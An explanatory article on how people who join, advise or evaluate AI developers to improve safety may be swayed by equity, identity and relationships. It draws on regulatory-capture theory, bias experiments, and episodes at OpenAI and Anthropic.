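# Cognitive and financial capture of AI safety insiders

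## What capture means and which insiders it concerns

In debates about AI safety, capture means that people who set out to make AI developers safer come to share those developers' views and interests for reasons other than evidence. Critics usually attribute this to money, belonging, dependence on access and a slow shift in what counts as normal. It concerns insiders, meaning anyone who joins, advises, evaluates or oversees an AI developer partly to make AI safer. The term comes from the study of government regulators, where scholars have argued about its meaning for decades.

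### Companies, institutes and evaluators

Frontier AI companies train the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of their staff build and sell models, but each company also employs people to work on safety. Some of them study alignment (getting a model to do what its developers intend) or interpretability (working out what happens inside it). Others test models for dangerous abilities, write policy, or protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

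*Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, sets out the usual case for joining. Safety researchers inside a company get stronger models, more computing power and better-informed collaborators, and people who write safety policy work near those who must carry it out. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* adds that an outsider's research helps only if people at the company read it, think it good enough to change what they are doing, and then use it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave more personal reasons in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* in November 2025, when he left a grantmaking organisation to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. He thought the job might be the best way he could help, though he was not confident of it, and he wanted closer contact with a process he had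 written about from afar.

Companies do much of their safety work under a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic (2026) describes its own, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, as built on if-then commitments. For example, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the company should have stricter protections against misuse and theft. By December 2025 twelve companies had published such policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024, since updated). Nine of the twelve set conditions for halting a model's release, and eight for halting its development. OpenAI's policy requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches "High" capability, and also during development for one that reaches "Critical". These policies began as voluntary promises, though California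 now requires large developers to publish one and comply with it. The companies still write and revise the policies themselves. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's.

Governments have also set up testing bodies. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than a hundred technical staff, including senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts there trying to trick a chatbot into giving instructions for making anthrax. The institute works with developers to test their latest systems, but it is not a regulator and, as Eastern Eye explains, does not approve or ban models. The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from August 2024,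 and MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports the three later ones. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that these agreements let the government evaluate models before their public release.

Outside evaluators are private organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research, that test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay, advises engineers never to join a frontier company and recommends these two organisations and the government institutes instead. The evaluators' staff still count as insiders, because they often need a developer's cooperation to do their jobs. Outside advisers and reviewers also count. Anthropic's 2026 policy requires the expert reviewers of its risk reports to be "free of major conflicts of interest",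 which implies that closeness to the company carries some risk.

### Regulatory capture

In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who would soon become US attorney general, advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the law that put railroads under a federal commission. Olney wrote that the older such a commission got, the more inclined it would be to "take the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the railroads captured their regulator. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, point out that it shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter predicted, not what the commission did.

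The best-known account of regulatory capture is the economist George Stigler's 1971 article *The theory of economic regulation*, which argues that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. The state has a power to compel that no firm has, so an industry with enough political power will ask it for subsidies, barriers against new competitors, curbs on substitute products and enforced prices. Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Texas and Louisiana limited a truck to 7,000 pounds of cargo if it served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the railroad, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one. The article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese observe in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, but readers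 have identified Stigler with it anyway.

Stigler also thought that scholars should infer a regulation's real purpose from who gained from it. This makes capture far too easy to find. Every regulation moves money around, so someone always gains, and a rule that serves the public well may still benefit some of the firms it regulates.

Carpenter and Moss require much more. They define regulatory capture as the repeated steering of regulation away from the public interest and toward the regulated industry, by the industry's intent and action. Anyone who alleges capture should give an account of the public interest that others could disprove, then show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's, and that the industry deliberately acted in ways that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. Showing that the industry had a motive is not enough. Hardly any case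 clearly meets this standard. Wallach notes in *What Is Regulatory Capture?* that Carpenter and Moss have doubts even about their best candidate, the Civil Aeronautics Board.

They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, industry pressure makes a regulation less useful to the public, but still better than no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would do better with no regulation at all, or with a new policy and agency built from scratch. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, express this as an inequality. Let B be the benefits of a regulation, K its costs, C the loss due to capture, and η the smallest net benefit that would make the regulation worth having. Without capture, the regulation is worth having if B − K ≥ η. Capture is strong when it brings the net benefit below that minimum, so that B − K − C < η.

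Suppose a rule brings benefits of 10 at a cost of 4, and η is zero. If capture causes a loss of 2, the public still comes out 4 ahead and the capture is weak, but a loss of 7 would leave the public 1 behind, which makes the capture strong. Moss and Carpenter suspect that capture is no worse than weak in most agencies.

### What capture is not

Corruption is an illicit exchange, and it can occur in an agency that industry has not captured. For example, some officials of the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw American offshore drilling until the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010, took bribes and lavish gifts from the firms they regulated. But Wallach describes research by Christopher Carrigan showing that the agency's eagerness to open new waters to drilling had broad public support and fit its mandate.

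Influence is a much wider category than capture. A company that sends a regulator sound data and wins the argument has influenced the rule without capturing anyone. Wallach criticises a study of the US Department of Transportation for inferring capture from the fact that business kept getting its way, since the same pattern would appear if business had the better arguments.

Ideology can also look like capture. Mine-safety regulators who are more lenient with mining firms under a Republican administration may be carrying out the policy voters chose.

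A hypocrite, by contrast, professes an aim they never held. An engineer who joins an AI company for the salary, and talks about safety only to get through the interview, has no commitment to safety for the company to distort. Mission drift can happen without any outside interest. A charity founded to study catastrophic risks might shift to teaching programming because its newer staff enjoy it more.

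These distinctions matter partly because the charge of capture is so convenient. Wallach complains that someone who calls an agency captured doesn't have to show why its policy is bad, because they can dismiss anyone who disagrees as a tool of special interests. The problem is worse with individuals, because a person who has been captured without noticing will deny it as sincerely as a person who hasn't been captured.

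### From regulators to employees

A regulator who puts a company's interests first has betrayed the job, but doing so is ordinarily part of an employee's job. Employees owe their company loyalty, and there is nothing wrong with Anthropic's staff wanting Anthropic to succeed. So the test of whether company insiders have been captured has to be whether they still serve the purpose they joined to serve.

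In ProMarket, Carpenter similarly suggested judging regulators by the intent of the statutes they administer, since the public interest is hard to define. For an insider, the closest equivalent to a statute is what they said they were joining to do.

Before starting at Anthropic, Carlsmith left an unusually clear record of his views, which anyone can now compare with his later conduct. He wrote that he was substantially more worried than a typical Anthropic colleague about catastrophe from misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend. He thought it plausible that he would have pushed harder for regulation. He also said that if the job kept him from the public writing he wanted to do, he would see that as a strong reason to leave.

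Carlsmith declined to promise that he would never move toward his new colleagues' views. Such a promise would have been odd, because some movement might be legitimate updating: changing one's mind because of good evidence or argument, including evidence that outsiders cannot see. *Should you work at a leading AI lab?*, an earlier version of the 80,000 Hours guide, describes the danger as changing your mind "without ever encountering an argument that you'd currently endorse". It is hard for outsiders to distinguish this from legitimate updating.

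The requirement of intent also has to loosen. Shares granted to keep good staff may bend their judgment even if the company doesn't intend it. Financial capture is a shift in judgment or conduct caused by the money a person stands to gain or lose. Cultural capture, a term from the legal scholar James Kwak, is a shift toward an industry's views through identity, status and relationships, without bribes or career rewards. Carpenter and Moss would apply their test of deliberate action by the industry even to cultural capture. Most claims about AI insiders would fail that test as they stand, so people who make them are using "capture" in a looser sense.

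The older standard still works for staff of government institutes, because they owe their duty to the public. If an institute cannot approve or ban a model, it has no rules for industry to weaken, but industry could still skew its choice of tests, the wording of its results and the advice that reaches ministers. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* proposes a usable threshold for evaluators and other groups that depend on outside funding: capture begins when the funding relationship damages the recipient's capacity to produce findings that threaten the funder. The same threshold could apply to access to models.

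### The argument in four premises

Set out in order, the capture argument runs as follows:

1. Insiders join in order to change an institution.
2. Joining exposes them to pressures unrelated to evidence.
3. These pressures shift their beliefs or conduct toward the institution.
4. The shift is large enough to cancel much of the good they hoped to do.

*Several promising software engineers have asked me* comes close to this in a passage headed "You Will Be Assimilated". It describes how pressure to advance the technology can distort "everything lab employees think, do, and say". To steer a company from within, a newcomer would have to win a position of influence, avoid capture, push the whole organisation against its economic incentives and then withstand the backlash. 80,000 Hours accepts that the pressures exist but expects a smaller effect. It considers a complete reversal of view unlikely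 because the leading companies are at least somewhat concerned about AI risk, but says readers should still allow for some influence on their views.

Both also give a separate reason not to join, which is that the work may speed up the arrival of dangerous systems. An insider whose views never changed could still do this harm, so joining could be a mistake even if the capture argument fails.

Each premise requires different evidence. What people said and did before they joined is evidence about their motives. If a company mostly hires people who already agree with it, its staff will sound alike even if nobody has changed their mind. That is a selection effect, not capture. Employment contracts, share grants, friendships and access agreements are evidence about exposure to pressure, but they cannot show that anyone gave way to it.

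Showing that beliefs or conduct shifted requires records of the same people before and after joining, or experiments that change what people stand to gain while keeping the facts fixed. Histories of other professions help less, because the facts usually changed along with the incentives.

The size of the effect is the hardest thing to establish, because it depends on which releases would have gone ahead sooner, and which safeguards would not exist, had the insiders stayed out. Someone who has become a little less critical of their employer may still do more good inside than out, much as a weakly captured regulation may still be worth having. To conclude from capture alone that safety-minded people should stay away, a critic has to show something closer to strong capture.

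## Company equity and self-serving judgment

Frontier AI companies pay many of their staff partly in shares, so an insider who argues for delaying a profitable model may be arguing for a cut in their own savings. That stake can change which conclusions they find convincing, and they may then give a skewed judgment of the risks in good faith.

Suppose a safety researcher tests whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. If the result looks alarming, she checks the scoring code, asks whether the test was realistic and runs it again. If it looks reassuring, she writes it up. These checks are good practice, but because she makes them only on alarming results, she will catch false alarms and miss false reassurances, and her reports will be too favourable on average.

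Self-serving bias is the tendency to judge evidence in a way that suits one's own interests. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) offers a theory of "moral seduction" to explain why professionals often don't realise how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

### Experiments on bias

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer tested the idea with a lawsuit in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). Autor (2006) describes the procedure in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*. In each pair of volunteers, one played a motorcyclist suing for $100,000 after a crash, and the other played the driver he was suing. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, and each knew the other had too. Each then guessed what a judge had awarded, with a $1 bonus for coming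 within $5,000 of the true figure, $30,560. They had half an hour to settle, and every five minutes without a deal cost each side $5,000 in legal fees. If they didn't settle in time, the judge's award applied. Every $10,000 in the case was worth $1 in real money.

Half the pairs learned which side they were on before reading the case, and the other half learned only after reading it and making their guesses. In the first group, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% in the second. Both groups had the same facts and the same money at stake, so the difference came from knowing whether they were plaintiff or defendant when they read the testimony.

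A salaried researcher learns which side they are on when they accept the job, usually before they see most of the company's internal evidence. Someone who wrote down their views before joining, as Carlsmith did, at least has an earlier estimate to compare with later ones. But the comparison with the volunteers is loose, because they were bargaining with an opponent over a few dollars, while a safety researcher is supposed to be trying to find out what is true.

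The effect may also be smaller than those figures suggest. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Participants who learned their side early were again less likely to settle, but the difference was much smaller than in 1995, and a Bayesian analysis favoured the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still judged the replication a success. The drop in settlements they found was entirely explained by how people weighed the legal arguments, the mechanism the original team had proposed.

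Auditors are a closer match for safety staff, since they have a professional duty to be objective about a company that pays them. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested 139 auditors from a Big Four firm on five hypothetical cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved 29% of the accounts, compared with 21% for those working for the investor.

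The difference is modest, but the auditors were under little pressure. They had no real client and no opinion to defend, and no money depended on their answers. They also had unusual reasons to be careful. All of them had recently left Arthur Andersen, which had collapsed after its conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

In a second experiment, Moore and colleagues tried to separate the effect of money from the effect of having a client. They put 112 volunteers into groups of four, each with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each of them, and gave everyone the same information about a company for sale. After advising their clients, the agents privately estimated the company's value, with a bonus for coming close to an expert panel's estimate of $14 million. Sellers' agents averaged $17.6 million and buyers' agents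 $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

Some agents received a flat fee, some a payment that depended on the sale price, and others could hope for more work from their client. The type of incentive made no significant difference to their private estimates. Even agents on a flat fee, who had nothing to gain by it, favoured their clients. A third experiment, in which every agent received a flat fee, produced the same kind of gap whether the agents had chatted with their clients or never met them.

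These results suggest that working for someone can bias judgment even when the pay doesn't depend on the conclusion. They are only weak evidence that shares are harmless. The second experiment had just 56 agents, about nine in each of six groups, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay. The agents also stood to gain or lose only a few dollars, whereas an early employee of a frontier company may own enough shares to retire on.

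Other studies of professionals have mixed results. In *Are Business Valuators Biased?*, Broekema, Strohmaier and colleagues found in two experiments with 331 participants that a client's interests could sway people who value businesses. But in *An experimental investigation of self-serving biases in an auditing trust game*, the bias disappeared when the people playing auditors belonged to groups that pressed them to conform to group goals. This counts against an earlier claim that auditors find objectivity "psychologically impossible" under current arrangements. It also suggests that a safety team with strong norms of its own could keep its shares from biasing its judgment, provided the team's goal is to get the answer right rather than to release the model.

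None of these experiments gave people something to own, but Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo did in *Valuing Peace* (*Econometrica*, 2019). Before Israel's 2015 election, they gave randomly chosen likely voters small holdings of Israeli or Palestinian financial assets and encouraged them to trade for up to seven weeks. These voters were more likely than a comparison group to vote for parties that supported the peace process.

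One vote can't move a share price, so the new owners had no financial reason to vote differently. Jha and Shayo found that the owners had become less opposed to concessions and more aware of the economic risks of conflict. They may have learned something true by following the markets, so the result isn't necessarily a simple case of bias. Similarly, an AI researcher who acquires shares may start to notice the commercial costs of caution. The experiment makes it more plausible that ownership changes views, but it can't show whether the new views are worse.

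### What a safety decision costs an insider

A simple sum shows how much money one person has riding on one decision:

expected personal cost = stake × fall in value × chance that one's voice decides

Suppose that postponing a major model would lower Anthropic's share price by 10%. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, reports that each co-founder holds about 240 million shares. Those shares are worth $19.9 billion at $83, the price in Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO) of November 2026. The junior researcher's $2 million below and the chances of deciding whether to postpone are invented for comparison.

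| | Junior researcher | Co-founder |
|---|---|---|
| Stake | $2 million | $19.9 billion |
| Fall in value | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of deciding | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Expected personal cost | $200 | $199 million |

The co-founder's expected cost is about a million times the researcher's. All seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, values that commitment at $112 billion at the IPO price. If a co-founder counts only the remaining fifth as their own, the expected cost drops to about $40 million, still some 200,000 times the researcher's.

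Small changes in the assumptions can change the estimate a lot. A researcher who runs the test that the release depends on might have a 1-in-20 chance of changing the outcome, which would raise the $200 figure to $10,000. Google DeepMind's staff receive shares in its parent company, Alphabet, which also earns a great deal from advertising, so their holdings would probably lose a smaller fraction of their value if a model were postponed. A postponement that prevented a disaster might even raise the share price in the long run. The estimate also leaves out the harm of falling out with an employer, which a researcher who resigns in protest suffers even if the company ignores them.

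The result measures a person's incentive. It doesn't measure bias, which is the gap between the judgment they reach and the one they would have reached from the same evidence without the stake. Two researchers with identical holdings have identical incentives, though one may be scrupulous and the other careless. The agents on a flat fee had no incentive to favour their clients, yet their estimates were badly skewed.

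The junior researcher loses only $200 in expectation by speaking up, which is reassuring about her honesty but much less so about her judgment. If the model turns out to be dangerous enough to postpone, she loses $200,000 whoever raises the alarm, so she has good reason to hope that it is safe. That hope could affect how she reads an ambiguous test, even if she would never keep quiet to save $200.

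### Shares at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's exit agreements are the clearest case of a frontier company using equity to influence what insiders do. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, which was pay they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance there, refused to sign and expected to lose equity that he put at about 85% of his family's net worth.

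Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI wide powers over former employees' equity. Within days of the first report, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it.

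For someone deciding whether to sign, the sum was much larger, because their whole stake was at risk and depended on their signature. A former researcher with $2 million in vested equity could lose all of it by keeping the right to speak, compared with $200 in the earlier example. The agreements also come closer than an ordinary share grant to the deliberate action that Carpenter and Moss require for capture, since OpenAI had tied the money to silence. But the agreements restricted what people said, and signing may not have changed what they believed. The main harm was to outsiders, who could no longer tell whether a former employee had nothing to say or had agreed to stay silent.

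At Anthropic the pressure comes from more ordinary terms. New employees have to stay six months before any of their shares vest, according to Axios' *Scoop*. Until the company went public, staff could sell shares only when it arranged a tender offer, in which buyers bid for them, as it did in 2026. On November 18 that year Anthropic priced its IPO at $83 a share, valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading and at $87.64 on their third. The price thus fell about 10%, as in the example above, within days and without any safety decision.

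Most holders still can't sell freely. Canelakes describes a lock-up, a contractual ban on selling, of up to 180 days for most holders and up to 365 for the co-founders, with earlier release possible after certain financial results. But MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that directors, officers, and current and former staff other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day, with more released in stages from December. Even so, many employees can't sell or give away most of their holdings until spring 2027. Until then they have a particular reason to dislike bad news, because a fall in the price this winter would reduce the value of shares they couldn't sell beforehand.

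Vesting dates add pressure to stay, and at least one researcher has resisted it. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after four months over his fears about AI, two months before any of his shares would have vested. His public resignation post drew more than 115 million views. He told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", though he still holds equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he worried about what pressure to race would do later.

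Coxon's choice shows that the prospect of shares doesn't keep everyone at a company. It can't show how many people stay for the shares, since those who stay may want the money, think the work is valuable, or both. Axios contrasts him with researchers, particularly from Google, who resigned over safety after years of work. Their stock had presumably vested by then, so they gave up less by leaving. If they kept their shares, they also kept a financial interest in the company they were criticising, which makes it somewhat harder to attribute their criticism to money.

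Anthropic's leaders appear to take the problem seriously. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, relays a report that the company asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock fell to zero. One candidate recalled answering that they would not be happy. The question may put off people who want only the money, but it is a poor measure of future judgment because candidates can guess the preferred answer, and even those who answer sincerely don't yet own the shares.

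### The debate over Carlsmith's equity

When Carlsmith announced that he was joining Anthropic, he wrote that he would try to stay financially comfortable with leaving the company and with its shares losing value, but acknowledged that some risk of distorted incentives would remain. A commenter under the post asked why he was taking equity at all, arguing that anyone helping to shape Claude's character should first make sure they wouldn't lose a fortune if their work suggested that further training or release was unsafe. The commenter later added that people can't yet measure AI risk well, so it will rarely be obvious that humanity's survival depends on a given decision, and that even honourable people tend to rationalise when the facts are that unclear.

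Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real and could do harm in two ways. Equity might bias his beliefs about safety, or it might make the best outcome for a shareholder differ from the best outcome for the world. He thought refusing equity would solve much of the problem, though a cash salary can also make people reluctant to cause trouble.

He weighed that against what the money could do. Some of it would go to charity, and he suspected that people who share his values should be glad that various Anthropic employees had not turned down their equity. He also admitted wanting some of the benefits for himself, including security, freedom to change careers and the means to help his family. He provisionally planned to accept the shares if he stayed long enough for them to vest, keep thinking about it, and give them up later if the balance changed.

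This reply is candid, but the experiments imply a weakness in the plan, because Carlsmith would be reconsidering his equity when it might already have biased him. If he had set a rule before joining, such as a list of events that would lead him to sell, the decision would have depended less on his later judgment.

An Anthropic employee who holds equity defended the practice more strongly. He said he hardly ever thought about his shares when he argued inside the company for things that would cost it money. He had made a binding pledge to give half of them to charity, and said he would have put more effort into reducing his taxes if money motivated him. He accepted that he was biased in many ways, but thought that friends, colleagues and a secure, high-status job distorted his judgment far more than shares did. He thought that choosing to live in Berkeley or San Francisco probably affected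 people's views at least ten times as much as shares.

Another commenter objected that people don't notice everything that influences them. The agents in the second auditing paper knew they had some bias but badly underestimated it, which supports the objection. The employee conceded that outsiders had no reason to take his word for it. The same experiments give some support to his view that surroundings influence people more than money does, because having a client skewed the agents' estimates and the method of payment made no detectable difference. His figure of ten times was a guess, and no experiment has compared the influence of a large shareholding with that of a circle of friends.

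Even if he is right, equity may still be worth addressing, because people can decline shares more easily than they can give up their friends. One participant accepted that colleagues' beliefs may compromise judgment more than shares do, and concluded that insiders should refuse the shares and also plan for the social pressure.

The commenters also disagreed about how people would receive a warning from a shareholder. Colleagues might trust it more because the speaker would lose money along with them. Outsiders often suspect that talk of catastrophe is a way to promote the product, so they might more readily trust someone who owns no shares.

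### Remedies

Paying safety staff in cash would remove their direct interest in the share price. The jobs would stay attractive if the cash were worth as much as the shares, but if it were worth less, safety work would lose people to better-paid work on making models more capable. Carlsmith raised this risk as a reason for caution about asking only safety staff to take a pay cut. Cash would not remove any bias that comes from working for the company. It would also do little about the largest conflicts, because the co-founders have far more equity and influence than any evaluator.

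Selling shares, or divestment, has a similar effect for people who have already earned them. Before the IPO, staff could sell only at tender offers, and the lock-up still prevents many of them from selling most of their shares. Once it ends, an employee could arrange to sell each batch as it vests, leaving only the unvested shares as a stake. Governments have long required officials to divest, though officials usually sell shares in companies they don't work for. A company that asked its own staff to divest would be giving up a way to retain them.

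A pledge to donate shares only partly removes the conflict of interest, because the donor still wants the shares to be worth a lot. Anthropic matches employees' donations with its own shares, three for one for longer-serving staff and one for one for newer staff. Suppose a longer-serving employee owns $10 million in shares and pledges half. The company adds $15 million, so charities stand to receive $20 million and she keeps $5 million. A 10% fall in the share price now costs her $500,000 instead of $1 million, but it also costs the charities $2 million. If she cares about the charities' money as much as her own, the pledge has raised the loss she would want to avoid from $1 million to $2.5 million.

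The Anthropic employee in the debate answered that his colleagues' donations would go to causes much like his own, so he already had almost all of this charitable incentive before he pledged anything. That is a fair defence of his own pledge, but it means the wider problem is worse, because even an employee with no shares would then have a reason to want the price to rise. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in the donation programme, and Canelakes cites an estimate that they have pledged about $23 billion in stock. The company has also put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, and its board may add another 2% of the company each time its value rises by half above a set baseline. Safety-minded people already support many of the causes that stand to benefit.

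The co-founders' pledge removes less of the conflict of interest than an employee's binding pledge. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company's filing describes the co-founders' pledge as voluntary and revocable. They may well intend to keep their word, but they can change their minds until they transfer the shares.

Disclosure is the cheapest remedy and perhaps the most disappointing. In 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested it by asking volunteers to guess the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high. When the second group had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and their average advice rose from about $20 to about $24. The guessers allowed for the exaggeration,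 but not enough, and their guesses were less accurate than without disclosure.

Safety researchers have reputations to protect and will see their readers again, so they may not react as those advisers did. But someone reading a safety report who learns that the lead evaluator owns $5 million in shares still wouldn't know how far to discount the finding that a model is safe.

Warning people about bias doesn't seem to help either. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) recall their earlier finding that people who had heard about self-serving bias expected it in their opponents but seemed to think themselves immune. Asking people to write down the weaknesses in their own case worked much better. In their experiment with 98 business students and the same motorcycle lawsuit, 35% of control pairs failed to settle, compared with 4% of pairs who had listed their weaknesses.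 The average gap between the two sides' predictions of the judge's award fell from about $21,800 to about $4,700.

AI companies could easily copy this by having whoever recommends a release write the best case against it first. The students had little more than a course grade at stake, so the exercise might work less well on someone with millions in shares. It would at least leave a written record that colleagues and outside reviewers could compare with what happened after the release.

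## Cultural capture through identity, status and relationships

The Anthropic employee who thought his friends and colleagues biased him more than his shares did was describing something close to cultural capture. Scholars took up the idea after the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. American bank regulators had repeatedly sided with the banks, and there was little sign that anyone had paid them to. Many regulators seem to have sincerely believed that looser rules were good for the public.

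### Buiter on the Federal Reserve

In August 2008 the economist Willem Buiter told a conference of central bankers at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, that the US Federal Reserve had come to see the world as Wall Street did. His paper, *Central banks and financial crises* (2008), called this "cognitive regulatory capture". He argued that Fed officials had ended up "internalising, as if by osmosis, the objectives, interests and perception of reality" of the industry they supervised, without anyone having bought, blackmailed or bribed them.

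His evidence was how the Fed had handled the crisis so far. On January 21, 2008, a holiday for American stock markets, European share prices fell sharply. The Fed held an unscheduled meeting and cut its main interest rate by three quarters of a percentage point, and Buiter could find no other news to explain the cut. The Fed had also begun lending to securities dealers against assets that were hard to price, and it let each dealer's own clearing bank value them, which invited inflated values. Buiter thought better arrangements had been available. He also said the European Central Bank, which didn't supervise banks, seemed much less moved by the banks' pleading.

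Buiter admitted that the interest-rate evidence was hard to interpret. A fall in share prices makes people poorer and can predict a recession, so a central bank that cared only about jobs and prices might also cut rates. He thought the Fed had cut by more than this could justify, partly because it overestimated how much struggling banks would damage the wider economy. The revised version of his paper is dated September 14, 2008. Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy the next day, and the United States went through its worst recession since the 1930s. Wall Street's warnings about the damage were closer to the truth than Buiter allowed. Regulators who share an industry's fears can therefore be right, though his complaint about the valuation of assets still stands.

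Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, tried to explain how the osmosis might work. There were respectable arguments that deregulation would make credit cheaper and easier to get, so he didn't claim that banks had captured their regulators in Carpenter and Moss's strict sense. He asked why officials found those arguments so convincing when many other people didn't. In 2003, for example, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervised national banks, proposed to exempt them from more state laws. It received over 2,700 letters, and the great majority of those that weren't form letters opposed the plan, but the agency kept the core of it.

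Kwak argued that regulators are more likely to accept a position when it comes from someone they see as part of their own group, someone of higher status, or someone in their social circle.

### Identity

People favour their own group even when the group means almost nothing. In the standard experiment, researchers sort volunteers at random or by some trivial preference, then have them share out money or play simple games. Kwak cites one study in which volunteers gave more money to members of their own group, rewarded them more readily and punished them less. Another found that trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than they trusted other trainees, even though they had been assigned to platoons at random.

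A regulator belongs to several groups at once, and her decisions may depend on which one she has in mind. Until 2010 no federal agency's main job was to protect bank customers, so few people became bank regulators to do that. Officials also moved between the agencies and the industry so often that Kwak describes the two sides as the same people at different points in their careers.

Kwak illustrates this with a story from 2010, when staff setting up the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau visited a large financial company. An executive from another office introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," the person said, and named the banking agency they worked for. Kwak gives no source for the story. He explains that agencies usually station a team of examiners inside a large bank, so this person may have seen the company's staff every day, and the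 remark could have meant little more than that they worked in the same building.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is his counterexample. People tend to join it because they want to protect the environment, and they expect themselves to act accordingly. Scholars often cite it as an agency that industry hasn't captured.

### Status

In one experiment, researchers gave volunteers a trivia quiz and then named some of them "stars". The volunteers thought the label reflected their scores, but it was effectively random. When the volunteers later bargained over money, the stars received better offers.

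People also copy those they look up to. In a study of charitable giving, low-status participants tended to follow a high-status person who gave first, while high-status participants were less likely to follow a low-status person. Status has most influence when people can't easily work out the right answer for themselves. Kwak quotes an anthropological example of a society that listens to its great turtle hunters on public affairs, although skill at catching turtles doesn't directly show political judgment.

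Before the crisis, bankers had that kind of authority in Washington. They were very rich, films and bestselling books had made finance glamorous, and financial firms hired, at the peak, 40% of the Princeton seniors who took jobs straight after graduating. Their methods were prestigious too. Regulators had to decide whether banks could use new statistical models to calculate how much capital they needed. An official who couldn't follow the mathematics had to choose between an old rule that everyone knew was wrong and a new theory that famous economists supported.

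Siding with the economists was sensible in some ways, and Kwak accepts that academic support can be a fair guide to whether a theory is correct. But he suspects that officials also liked the prestige of holding the most advanced view. Even the officials themselves would find it very hard to separate the two motives.

### Relationships

It is harder to act against someone you know. Kwak quotes the blogger Steve Randy Waldman, who went to a meeting at the US Treasury in 2009 where the only material benefit was cookies. Waldman came away with more sympathy for the officials he had met and concluded that he had been "corrupted, a little".

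The pressure grows when people can see what you do and will meet you again. In a study of supermarket cashiers, a cashier's speed depended on the speed of the colleagues directly behind her, who could watch her work. The effect disappeared if their shifts rarely overlapped with hers.

Consumer groups could in principle put the same pressure on regulators, but they meet with them less often. Early in 2011 Gary Gensler, who ran the agency that regulates derivatives, said it had held 475 meetings in five months and that probably more than 90% were with large institutions or corporations. This was after the financial crisis, when the public was paying unusual attention to banking.

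ProMarket describes two rare records of what went on inside a regulator. In 2009 the New York Fed asked David Beim of Columbia University to review how it supervised banks. He reported that a number of people believed supervisors showed the banks "excessive deference" and so were less aggressive in finding and pursuing problems. A few years later Carmen Segarra, an examiner there, secretly recorded her colleagues. On one recording her supervisor urges her to soften her view that Goldman Sachs had no policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed fired her soon after she clashed with her superiors. Both records fit Kwak's theory, though supervisors who simply wanted to avoid conflict might have behaved the same way.

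The laboratory evidence also supports Kwak's theory only indirectly. Most of the experiments he cites measure how people share money or whom they trust, but his theory depends on people adopting mistaken views on technical questions because of who presents them. The studies of copying come closest, but giving to the same charity as a high-status donor is very different from accepting a bad theory of mortgage risk.

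### Surveys and reviews

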